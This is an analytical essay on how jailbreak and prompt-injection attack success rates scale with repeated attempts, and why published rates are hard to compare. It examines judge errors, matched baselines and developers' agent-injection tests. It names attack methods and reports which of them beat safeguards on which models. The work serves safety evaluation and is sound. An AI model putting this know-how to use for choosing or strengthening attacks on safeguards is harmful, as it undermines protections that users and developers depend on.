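When each altered version of a request gets one answer, forecasts depend only on the request's average success probability. In Biroli's model, this average is approximately log-normally distributed across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the fitted median is about 1.2%, and roughly two-thirds of requests have averages between 0.2% and 7%.

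A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with a similar middle. As the attacker keeps trying, the supply of very hard requests runs out sooner, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster. Biroli measures this with the local exponent, the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. A pure power law has the same local exponent at every budget. With the Beta example above, it would be 0.36 at 30 attempts, 0.39 at 100 and about 0.40 from then on. The measurements on Qwen2.5-7B kept rising instead, whichever of two AI judges scored the answers:

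| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Biroli's model, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

With an exponent of 0.33, a tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share roughly in half. With an exponent of 0.89, the same increase would cut it to about an eighth of its previous value.

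Biroli tested the forecasts on two Qwen models with 400 harmful requests. He fitted each method to data from up to 100 altered versions per request, then compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 versions. His main tests altered requests by adding noise inside the model, which requires access to its weights, but the same structure also fitted changes to the text. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was wrong, so 1.0 would be perfect:

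| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Beta model | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The log-normal model fits clearly better, including on requests that Biroli had left out of the fitting. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. On the 3B model, the Beta model was equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and the two differed only once fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken. Both models would have put the any-of-k rate above 99.8% at that point. The gap matters more on the 7B model, where Biroli's fitted curve gives an any-of-k rate of about 63% at 100 attempts, 93% at 1,000 and 99.6% at 10,000. An error that doubled the unbroken share would change the any-of-k rate by seven percentage points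 at 1,000 attempts but by less than half a point at 10,000.

SABER's small errors at 1,000 attempts are therefore compatible with Biroli's results. If the exponent drifts upwards, forecasts with a fixed exponent should tend to underestimate the attacker's success. Both SABER and Hughes and colleagues' fitted curve did so. Either model should be good enough for most decisions when the attacker's budget is ten times the test's. At a hundred times, the evidence favours Biroli's, though it comes from small open models under one kind of attack. Neither Biroli nor Feng and colleagues tested the leading models of the time.

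### Prompts and answers as separate budgets

Biroli's model is also useful because it separates the number of altered prompts from the number of answers per prompt, which many tests treat as interchangeable. Suppose one in ten altered versions of a request always gets a harmful answer, and the other nine never do. An attacker who sends 100 versions once each almost always succeeds. One who sends ten versions ten times each succeeds 65% of the time, and one who sends a single version 100 times succeeds 10% of the time. All three make 100 attempts, and the average failure rate is 10% in each case.

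Jensen's inequality also applies to variation between versions of one request. Biroli shows that for a fixed total number of attempts, trying new versions is always at least as effective as sampling repeated answers to the same version. When each answer has only a small chance of being harmful, the two are nearly equivalent for the first few answers, and then the benefit of repetition declines. A forecast from 100 answers to one prompt can't replace a forecast from one answer to each of 100 prompts.

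The temperature setting also affects the forecast. Using data from one temperature, Biroli predicted success rates at four others with about a quarter of the error of a simpler model in which temperature acts on both barriers. Without such predictions, a developer who changes the temperature after a test would have to repeat the measurements.

### An exponential regime or a short list

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, or with a weak one, the unbroken share fell as a power of k. When they added optimised text to the requests, some models gave way much faster, and the curve needed an exponential term:

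unbroken share ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The constants C, ν and μ depend on the model and the attack. The exponential term appears if every request has at least some minimum chance of failure per attempt. If that minimum is 1%, no more than about 0.004% of requests can be expected to get through 1,000 attempts without a failure. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the exponential term disappears, leaving a power law. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in the small model Llama-3.2-3B under attack, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

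Biroli replies that a short list of requests can produce the same pattern. Every finite list has a hardest request. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken falls exponentially. In his data, the shift to an exponential fall came at about 100 attempts on the 3B model with the Granite judge. When he analysed random subsets of the list, the shift came later for larger subsets, as his explanation predicts.

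This reply is convincing for his own data. He didn't repeat the experiments of Halder and colleagues, whose attacks used optimised text instead of random noise, and he says only that their result is consistent with a short list. An attack strong enough to give every request a real chance of failure could still produce a true exponential regime. The fast fall that Schaeffer and colleagues explain for Llama 3 8B could also come from either a short list or a true exponential regime, because the attacker broke every request on the list.

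Errors by the judge are another possible cause. Biroli checked 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, he found harmful content in only 2 of 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests. At that rate, even if the model never gave a harmful answer, a judge would count a request as broken within 100 attempts about three times out of four. The curve at large budgets would then measure the judge's mistakes.

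With stricter labels, which required both judges to agree, up to 43 of the 400 requests produced no failures in 10,000 attempts. The log-normal model still predicted the curve well, so its success does not depend on Granite's errors. But the absolute rates changed so much that Biroli warns against reading them as rates of harm.

### Where the forecasts fail

None of these methods allows for an adaptive attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that the number of attempts an adaptive attacker needs depends on how much information each reply reveals, and that attackers who ignore this information need far more attempts. Biroli explicitly excludes adaptive attacks from his model. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* includes some adaptive attacks by measuring success against the attacker's computing power instead of the number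 of attempts. It fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, which describes the attacks tested but doesn't show what a new method would achieve.

Dependence between attempts can also make a forecast too high. This dependence can come from the test itself, as with the near-identical attempts of Zhang and colleagues, or from a defence. A fixed classifier that blocks a prompt will block it again if it is resent, but if the target model itself classifies requests as safe or unsafe, its output may be partly random, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance. Zhang and colleagues found that removing this randomness weakened repeated attacks on the self-assessing defence much more than attacks on undefended models. A forecast made with one defence therefore can't be reused for another, even if both block the same share of single attempts.

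Goals that never break during the test cause a more basic difficulty. A goal with p = 1 in 10,000 will survive 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it looks the same as a goal that can never break. After 10,000 attempts the difference is plain, since the attacker has a 63% chance of success on the first and none on the second. Feng and colleagues offer an extended model in which a share π of goals is unbreakable:

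any-of-k rate ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − C · k^(−α))

This curve levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%. If π is 10% and the other goals follow the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the any-of-k rate is 66% at 100 attempts and 80% at 1,000, and never exceeds 90%. A test with 100 attempts per goal provides little evidence about π, because a slightly different α could fit the same data with no unbreakable goals.

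Biroli treats unbroken goals as censored, meaning that their barriers are known only to be above a certain height. This is better than leaving them out, which made Llama-3.1-8B look weaker than it was, but it doesn't reveal how high the barriers are. On a second list of 200 requests, between 86 and 135 remained unbroken after 1,950 attempts under the stricter labels. All the forecasting methods were almost equally accurate there, and the data covered too little of the curve to distinguish them.

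### Settling the shape of the tail

Separating these explanations would require many more requests. If 0.4% of requests remain unbroken, a set of 400 leaves only one or two, too few to show whether a curve is bending. A set of 10,000 would leave about 40, enough to detect a factor-of-two error.

Testing more goals need not take proportionally more attempts. Every forecasting method needs a full set of, say, 100 attempts per goal, but after that the tester can stop working on a goal once an attempt has succeeded. If 10,000 goals resembled those in Biroli's test of Qwen2.5-7B, making up to 10,000 attempts at each would take about 3.5 million attempts in total. His run of 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests took 4 million. Finding 10,000 harmful requests that aren't near-copies of one another would probably be harder than running the attempts.

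The tester would publish the forecasts from the first 100 attempts before continuing, then repeat the analysis on random subsets of 400, 1,000 and 3,000 requests. An exponential fall caused by a short list of requests should begin later as the subsets grow, while one caused by a minimum chance of failure on every request should begin at about the same number of attempts. A person would have to check the successes on the hardest requests, and the attack would resume whenever a success was a false positive. Otherwise the judge's error rate could be mistaken for a minimum chance of failure in the target model.

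## Whether published attack success rates measure the same thing

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 uses the same attack, judge and list of requests throughout. Readers of published rates usually want to compare results from different tests to learn which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Those comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate the same quantity, and in jailbreak research they often estimate different ones.

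Even the rates that one developer publishes for the same model can measure different things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% for attacks sent directly through chat and an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The agent rate is about 75 times the chat rate, but OpenAI used different attacks in the two tests, so the ratio does not measure how much more vulnerable the model is when it works as an agent.

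Rates from different companies are even harder to compare. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had published prompt injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score on a test of known attacks, Meta used a different test with 97 tasks, and Google published no such results for Gemini 3.

### What a rate is an estimate of

In a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The threat model and the rule for combining attempts determine which probability it estimates. A one-attempt rate and an any-of-k rate therefore estimate different things, even though papers publish both as the "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on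 the standard one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

They set two conditions for a comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures its quantity accurately. A jailbreak test is valid in this sense if its requests represent the attacker's goals and the judge's verdicts match the criterion for success.

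Using the same procedure on two models doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing in both. For example, if a developer has trained a new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark measures something different on that model than it did on the old one. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but it can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

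Two rates with the same k can still differ in how the tester chose the attack. Some researchers tune an attack on one set of requests and score it on another, while others use the same set for both. Suppose a tester tries 50 versions of an attack on 100 requests, and every version has a 20% chance of success on every request. The best of the 50 will typically succeed on about 29% of those requests by luck alone, but would succeed on only about 20% of new ones.

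### Three comparisons re-examined

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this framework to well-known jailbreak studies. In one, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested two attacks on Meta's chat model Llama 2-13B. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, generation exploitation, and 31% for GCG, an established method.

Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings. The researchers drew 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. This makes the attack's 89% success rate close to an any-of-392 rate. GCG adds optimised text to the request. The researchers ran 500 steps of optimisation and then drew a single answer, so its 31% is a one-attempt rate. An attack with a 31% one-attempt rate could have an any-of-392 rate anywhere from 31% to nearly 100%, so the experiment doesn't show which attack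 is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would take 392 of the prompts GCG produces during its 500 steps and count a success if any of them works.

That would equalise the number of answers but not the amount of computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculate that drawing one answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation in a standard GCG attack. By that estimate, 392 answers would use less than 4% of the computation in a GCG run, so the original comparison favoured GCG on that measure.

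Huang, Gupta and colleagues also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, mainly the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, so most of the apparent danger of a high temperature came from combining it with many attempts. This was clearest for the 13B model. For the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably, so the original claim is partly right for that model.

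Their last example is a large study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak got about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the request in its original wording, got only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 attempts on Llama 2-7B, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline's success rate reached 83%. The best jailbreak had scored 88% (±4 points), and most of the others had scored below 60%.

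The 83% justifies demanding a matched baseline, but it probably overstates what resampling achieves. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that they used a different judge from the original study, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Their judge was the classifier released by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same classifier to their 100 answers per unaltered request, 80% of requests counted as successes, almost twice the 42% from their informal reading. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature to 2.0, far above the usual 0.7 to 1.0. When Beyer and colleagues raised the temperature of a newer Llama model towards 2.0, its answers quickly became incoherent.

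The list of requests also helped the baseline. Llama 2-7B complied with 31% of them on the first attempt, and some were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that inspired them. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something, without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues treated the high success rate in this category as a sign of weakness against political misuse. But a difference between categories can just as easily mean that one list of requests is milder than another.

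### How strong plain resampling is

Beyer and colleagues used the same 100 HarmBench requests, judge and temperature (0.7) throughout, so their data allow a cleaner comparison. The table compares plain requests with two attacks, PAIR and a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. Each figure is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request, 10 answers | Plain request, 100 answers | PAIR, 50 answers | Judge-guided GCG, 50 answers |
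|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19% | 32% | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 36% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 2% | 4% | 12% | 54% |

On Llama 3.1, PAIR's 36% falls between the results for 10 and 100 plain requests, so PAIR's rewriting seems to have added little. On the last model, 100 plain requests rarely worked, but judge-guided GCG succeeded on more than half of the goals. If the baseline had been given only one attempt, both attacks would have appeared to be a large improvement on both models. The matched baseline shows that GCG's gain on the last model is real, while PAIR's gain on Llama 3.1 is doubtful.

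Resampling with random changes to the prompt is a stronger competitor. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave this attack, called Best-of-N, and ten others the same limit of 100 calls to the target model for each of 200 requests. Averaged over five models, Best-of-N succeeded on 81% of requests, beating six of the seven attacks that use a second AI model to search for prompts. On GPT-4o alone, however, it succeeded on 54.5%, and five of those seven attacks did better.

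### Choosing the unit of the budget

Matching k requires deciding what to count, and Nguyen and colleagues show how much that decision affects the results. They compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. DeepInception places the request inside a fictional story, and the other attack repeatedly rewords the request. In the original setup, DeepInception got one answer per goal, while the rewording attack could get up to 25, from five separate searches of five rounds each. The researchers then limited both attacks to five answers, which left the rewording attack with a single search.

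| Setup | DeepInception | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer against up to 25 | 32% | 64% |
| Up to 5 answers each | 66% | 16% |

Rewording led by 32 points in the first setup and trailed by 50 in the second. With 50 goals, each gap has a standard error of about nine points, so chance in the choice of goals is unlikely to explain the reversal, although the researchers did not repeat the runs. They changed both the number of searches and the number of answers, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A ranking can also reverse because the attacks' success curves cross as k grows, even if neither attack changes how it searches.

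He and colleagues argue for counting calls to the target model. Every attack that lacks access to the model's internals has to make these calls, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them through quotas and account bans. Their protocol counts each answer as a call, even when the provider returns several answers at once, and records calls to the attacker's own AI model separately. The most successful attack in their test, ReNeLLM, needed an average of 3.9 target calls per request, but it kept that number low by rewriting and screening its prompts many times before sending any.

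Beyer and colleagues instead count computation, which suits an attacker with a copy of the model but is hard to estimate when the developer does not disclose the model's size. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price can combine all the other measures of effort in one figure, but it changes whenever providers change their rates.

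No unit is right for every attacker, so a report that gives several counts is more useful than one that gives a single total. Other results in the same paper rarely supply the missing counts. Maple and colleagues note that researchers who test several versions of an attack usually do so to justify their choice of settings, and that two papers' best-case rates may not be comparable if one attack depends much more on its settings than the other.

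### Different judges, different winners

Even with equal budgets, two judges can disagree about which attack won. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. One was the rule that searches for stock refusal phrases. Another was the classifier from Huang, Gupta and colleagues, and the third was an AI model with written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer is. These are the mean success rates for four of the attacks:

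| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | AI model with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under the phrase rule and the classifier, and last under the AI model. The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. The classifier was not always more lenient than the AI model, since it scored DeepInception at zero. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the two may apply different criteria.

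An imperfect judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Let α be the true success rate on one attempt, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The expected published rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on one model, but 76% and 16% on the other, the published failure rates would be 60% and 46%. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough, and they recommend publishing its error rates separately for each model and attack.

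One jailbreak study found that its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, which of two models looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### How "at least one" multiplies a judge's errors

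A judge's false alarms add up over attempts in the same way as a model's failures. The table gives the share of goals that a judge would wrongly count as broken if the model never failed and the judge's errors were independent:

| False alarms per answer | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
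| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | practically 100% |

To keep the share of goals wrongly counted as broken below 5% at k = 100, a judge can make at most about one false alarm in 2,000 acceptable answers. To confirm this with 95% confidence, people would have to check its verdicts on almost 6,000 acceptable answers and find no errors. Most validation sets are far smaller. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against one person's labels for 100 answers, none of which came from a repeated attack.

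The table shows the worst case for a given average error rate. If a judge's false alarms all occur on the same few goals, repeated attempts add little error, for the same reason that model B's any-of-100 rate stayed at 1%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same stored answers with two judges. One asked whether the answer carried out the harmful task. The other was a guard classifier, a model built to detect harmful content in conversations. On Gemma-2-9B, protected by a defence that rewords each request, the judges differed by 16 points per attempt and by 58 points over 100 attempts:

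| Judge | Average success per attempt | Any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the answer completes the task | 1.9% | 41% |
| Guard classifier | 18.2% | 99% |

The defence's rewording often repeated the harmful request, and the classifier flagged the repetition even when the answer gave no help. *Fair ASR* also used a guard classifier, LlamaGuard 4, to compare its 11 attacks. If LlamaGuard 4 makes similar mistakes, attacks that lead the model to repeat the request would rank too high, and equal budgets would not correct that.

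When a model fails often, a large k can instead hide disagreement between judges. Without the defence, an attack on the same model succeeded on 52% of attempts according to the task judge and 67% according to the classifier, but the any-of-100 rates were 97% and 93% respectively. Nearly every goal had so many successes that a few disputed verdicts made little difference.

Beyer and colleagues rely on this effect to defend their own results. Two people reviewed 400 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with only 59% of the flags in single-answer tests, and with 54% in tests where the judge had flagged just one of many answers. After the researchers corrected their success rates, the one-attempt rate for GCG on Llama 3.1 fell from 32% to 25%, but the any-of-50 rate fell only from 65% to 62%. If each flag has an independent 54% chance of being right, the chance that all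 of a goal's flags are wrong is 46% with one flag and about 2% with five.

The correction has two weaknesses. First, the text and the table do not match, because multiplying 32% by 0.59 gives 19%, whereas the published 25% implies that nearly 80% of the flags were right. Second, the calculation for 50 answers assumes that the judge's mistakes on one goal are independent. The translated requests in the study by Nguyen and colleagues suggest otherwise. A model that misunderstands a request once may well do so again, and the judge may then make the same error on each answer, so five flags could all be wrong for the same reason.

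Requiring repeated verdicts to agree, as in *The Great Pretender*, reduces random false alarms but not systematic ones. If a judge flags acceptable answers at random 1% of the time, requiring two independent verdicts to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% of answers, or about 1% of goals at k = 100. If the judge always mistakes a translation for a harmful answer, the repeated verdicts will agree and the false alarm will remain.

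### Attempts that only repeat each other

Zhang and colleagues found nearly identical attempts in their own experiments with a fixed-template attack, which sent the same prompt 100 times. They had also set the target model's temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, so the only remaining variation came from tiny numerical differences in how the software processed groups of requests. They had labelled the result as success within 100 attempts, but it was in effect the result of a single attempt.

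Nobody could have noticed the fault by reading individual answers, since each one was a real answer from the model. The team checked all 95 sets of repeated attempts in its records and found the fault in 6 of the 18 sets from one round of experiments and in the matching sets from three earlier rounds. It then raised the temperature to 1.0 for every attack, including those that had worked properly, to keep the comparison between attacks fair, and reran the whole set of experiments.

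As a check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each goal, taking the median over goals, and dividing by the number of attempts. After the repair, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value is a reason to investigate but does not always indicate a fault, since an effective screening classifier that blocks every prompt also returns the same refusal each time.

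A high value is not conclusive either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model could give slightly different answers even under settings that should have removed all randomness. In one pair of answers, the first mentioned influencing people's "behavior" and the other their "thoughts and behaviors". A check for exact copies would count these as two distinct answers, although the second attempt gave the attacker almost nothing new.

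Different prompts can also vary greatly in how useful they are as attempts. Zhang and colleagues sent two screening classifiers 100 distinct versions of each request, made either by scrambling characters or by paraphrasing. One classifier let through at least one scrambled version for 93 of 100 requests and at least one paraphrase for 67. For the other classifier, the counts were 53 and 86. Although k was always 100, the number of useful attempts depended on whether the changes affected the features the classifier used.

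For attacks with a fixed list of templates, He and colleagues avoid the problem by trying each template only once, at temperature 0. An attack with eight templates gets an any-of-8 rate, and that rate stays the same at larger budgets. Resending the templates at a higher temperature would be a different attack, which the tester could measure separately.

### A rate can be valid without being comparable

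Testers can reply that they never meant their figures to be used in a ranking. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) supports the principle behind this reply. It follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a result, not to a benchmark or judge in the abstract. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also assesses each test against the claim it is meant to support, and checks whether the test measures the intended property, covers all relevant aspects of it, and gives results that carry over to other settings.

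Suppose a developer hijacks its own agent on 40 of 100 private tasks, installs a new filter, and then hijacks it on only 5. This is good evidence that the filter stops those attacks, and the developer doesn't need a rival's results to interpret it. Red teaming that looks for examples of failure doesn't need a rate at all, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it because one confirmed dangerous answer proves that the model can produce it.

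The reply supports the developer's conclusion, but it doesn't justify a customer using the 5% to choose between two companies. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* says that readers who add their own deployment rates or weights to a result create a new use that needs its own evidence. Even the developer has to make sure that the judge is equally accurate before and after the change. If the filter makes the agent's refusals shorter or differently worded, some of the fall from 40% to 5% could come from a change in the judge's accuracy.

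Independent testers can meet more of the conditions for comparison by running the same test on many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for 54 models, the chance that one attempt will break the model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026 the tracker listed chemical misuse rates of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan states that these rates are for one attempt, but they don't show which model would hold up better against 100 attempts.

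### What a report must state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a published rate, and the other studies add a few more. For a comparison between two rates, the minimum is:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Success | The criterion and score threshold, and whether an unhelpful answer without a refusal counts |
| Goals | The list of requests, how the tester chose them, and whether the tester also tuned the attack on them |
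| Target | The model version, system instructions, temperature and any added defences |
| Attempts | The number per goal, what changes between them, when the attack stops, and the share of distinct answers |
| Scoring | Whether the rate is an average, any-of-k or all-of-k, and whether a scoring model picks answers before the judge sees them |
| Other costs | Calls to the attacker's own models and the computation spent on optimising prompts |
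| Baseline | The result for unaltered requests with the same settings and number of attempts |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, and its error rates for each model and attack, both per answer and per goal |
| Uncertainty | How much the rate changes when the tester repeats the whole test |

If one report gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and another only at 10, a reader can compare them at 10. Differences in the judge or the goals are harder to correct afterwards, unless the testers kept every prompt and answer in its original order. With those records, another researcher can run a new judge over both sets of answers, recount the successes at a smaller k and leave out goals that the two tests don't share. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough for this.

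## How far the two numbers differ in developers' own tests

The average failure rate and the any-of-k rate are easiest to compare when a tester scores the same attempts both ways, as Anthropic does for prompt injection. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capabilities report released with the model in July, lists both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. When Opus 5 worked as a coding agent, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios (33%), a rate almost 60 times as high.

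### The tests

The card covers four tests:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark | A fixed set from a public competition | 28 | Results given for up to 15 |
| Coding | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 40 | 200 |
| Computer use | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 14 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Professional red-teamers | 129 | 10 |

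Gray Swan built the shared benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Competitors wrote injections meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The benchmark runs the same attacks against every model, and the published rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

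The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. For the coding test, Shade trains against earlier Claude models and then attacks the new one without further training. In the browser test, a program inside each environment checks whether the injection worked, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

### Failures in the coding test

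These are the coding results for four models, with thinking turned on (the model reasons in writing before it acts) and no added safeguards. The last column is calculated from the attempt rate using the simple formula, which assumes that every scenario is equally hard.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 | 19 |
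| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 24 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 40 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios for every model because successes cluster in the easier ones. Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread across the scenarios at random, they would have broken about 27, give or take four. They broke 13, which is far too few for chance to explain. Every attempt failed in the other 27 scenarios.

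The same figures imply that an attacker with ten attempts would have succeeded in between 3.6% and 5.3% of the scenarios, if the order of attempts doesn't matter. The lower figure applies if one scenario accounts for most of the 45 successes, and the higher one if the successes are spread evenly across the 13 broken scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 therefore rises from 0.56% at one attempt to about 4% or 5% at ten and 33% at 200. Anthropic could remove the uncertainty by publishing the number of successes for each scenario.

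The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. Anthropic calls the change a substantial improvement and cites the attempt rates as support. Both figures are accurate, but a customer worried about a persistent attacker would find the drop in broken scenarios less reassuring.

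In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 (3.70% of attempts) as against Sonnet 5 (0.93%). But the number of scenarios in which each model failed at least once was similar, at 11 of 129 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's 12 successful attacks were spread over its 9 scenarios almost as widely as chance would have spread them. Opus 5 had about 48 successful attacks, an average of more than four in ten attempts in each scenario where it failed. The pair resembles the imaginary models A and B, except that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have different averages.

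### When a safeguard seems to break more scenarios

Anthropic repeated the coding test with prompt injection probes, which inspect the material an agent has fetched and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The probes cut Opus 5's attempt rate from 0.56% to 0.18% and its broken scenarios from 13 to 4. With the probes, Mythos 5's attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but its broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

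These results don't show that the probes made Mythos 5 easier to attack. The two attempt rates correspond to about 36 and 33 successes out of 8,000, so the probes made little measurable difference. The number of scenarios broken can vary by a few between runs of the same system, because many scenarios break rarely. If an attack on one scenario works once in 200 attempts on average, a run of 200 attempts will break that scenario 63% of the time, and two identical runs would give different results for it almost half the time.

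A rise from 8 to 11 means that at least three scenarios changed status. Even if exactly three changed, all in the same direction, that is no more surprising than three coin tosses landing the same way, which happens one time in four. If more than three changed, some in each direction, the evidence is even weaker.

An error in the July tests allows a rough check of how much results vary between similar runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some of the earlier runs. Claude 5 runs marked "without thinking" had thinking turned on because the default setting had changed. July's two rows for Opus 5 in coding therefore come from similar tests, although the thinking settings may not have been identical. One row has 0.56% of attempts and 13 scenarios, and the other has 0.41% and 8. If similar runs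 can differ by five scenarios, the difference of three for Mythos 5 means little.

The attempt rate is less steady than one based on thousands of independent attempts, because all 200 attempts at a scenario share the same task and attacker. In July's computer-use test, Opus 5 failed on 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in a single scenario. If Gray Swan had left that scenario out, both of Opus 5's rates would have been zero. Applied to the 0.54% rate, the simple formula would have predicted nine broken scenarios out of 14.

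A margin of error for either rate should therefore reflect the number of scenarios. Opus 5's breaks in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios would be compatible with a true any-of-200 rate of about 20% to 48% if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a coding agent meets. But people designed these scenarios to be attacked, so the uncertainty about other situations is larger.

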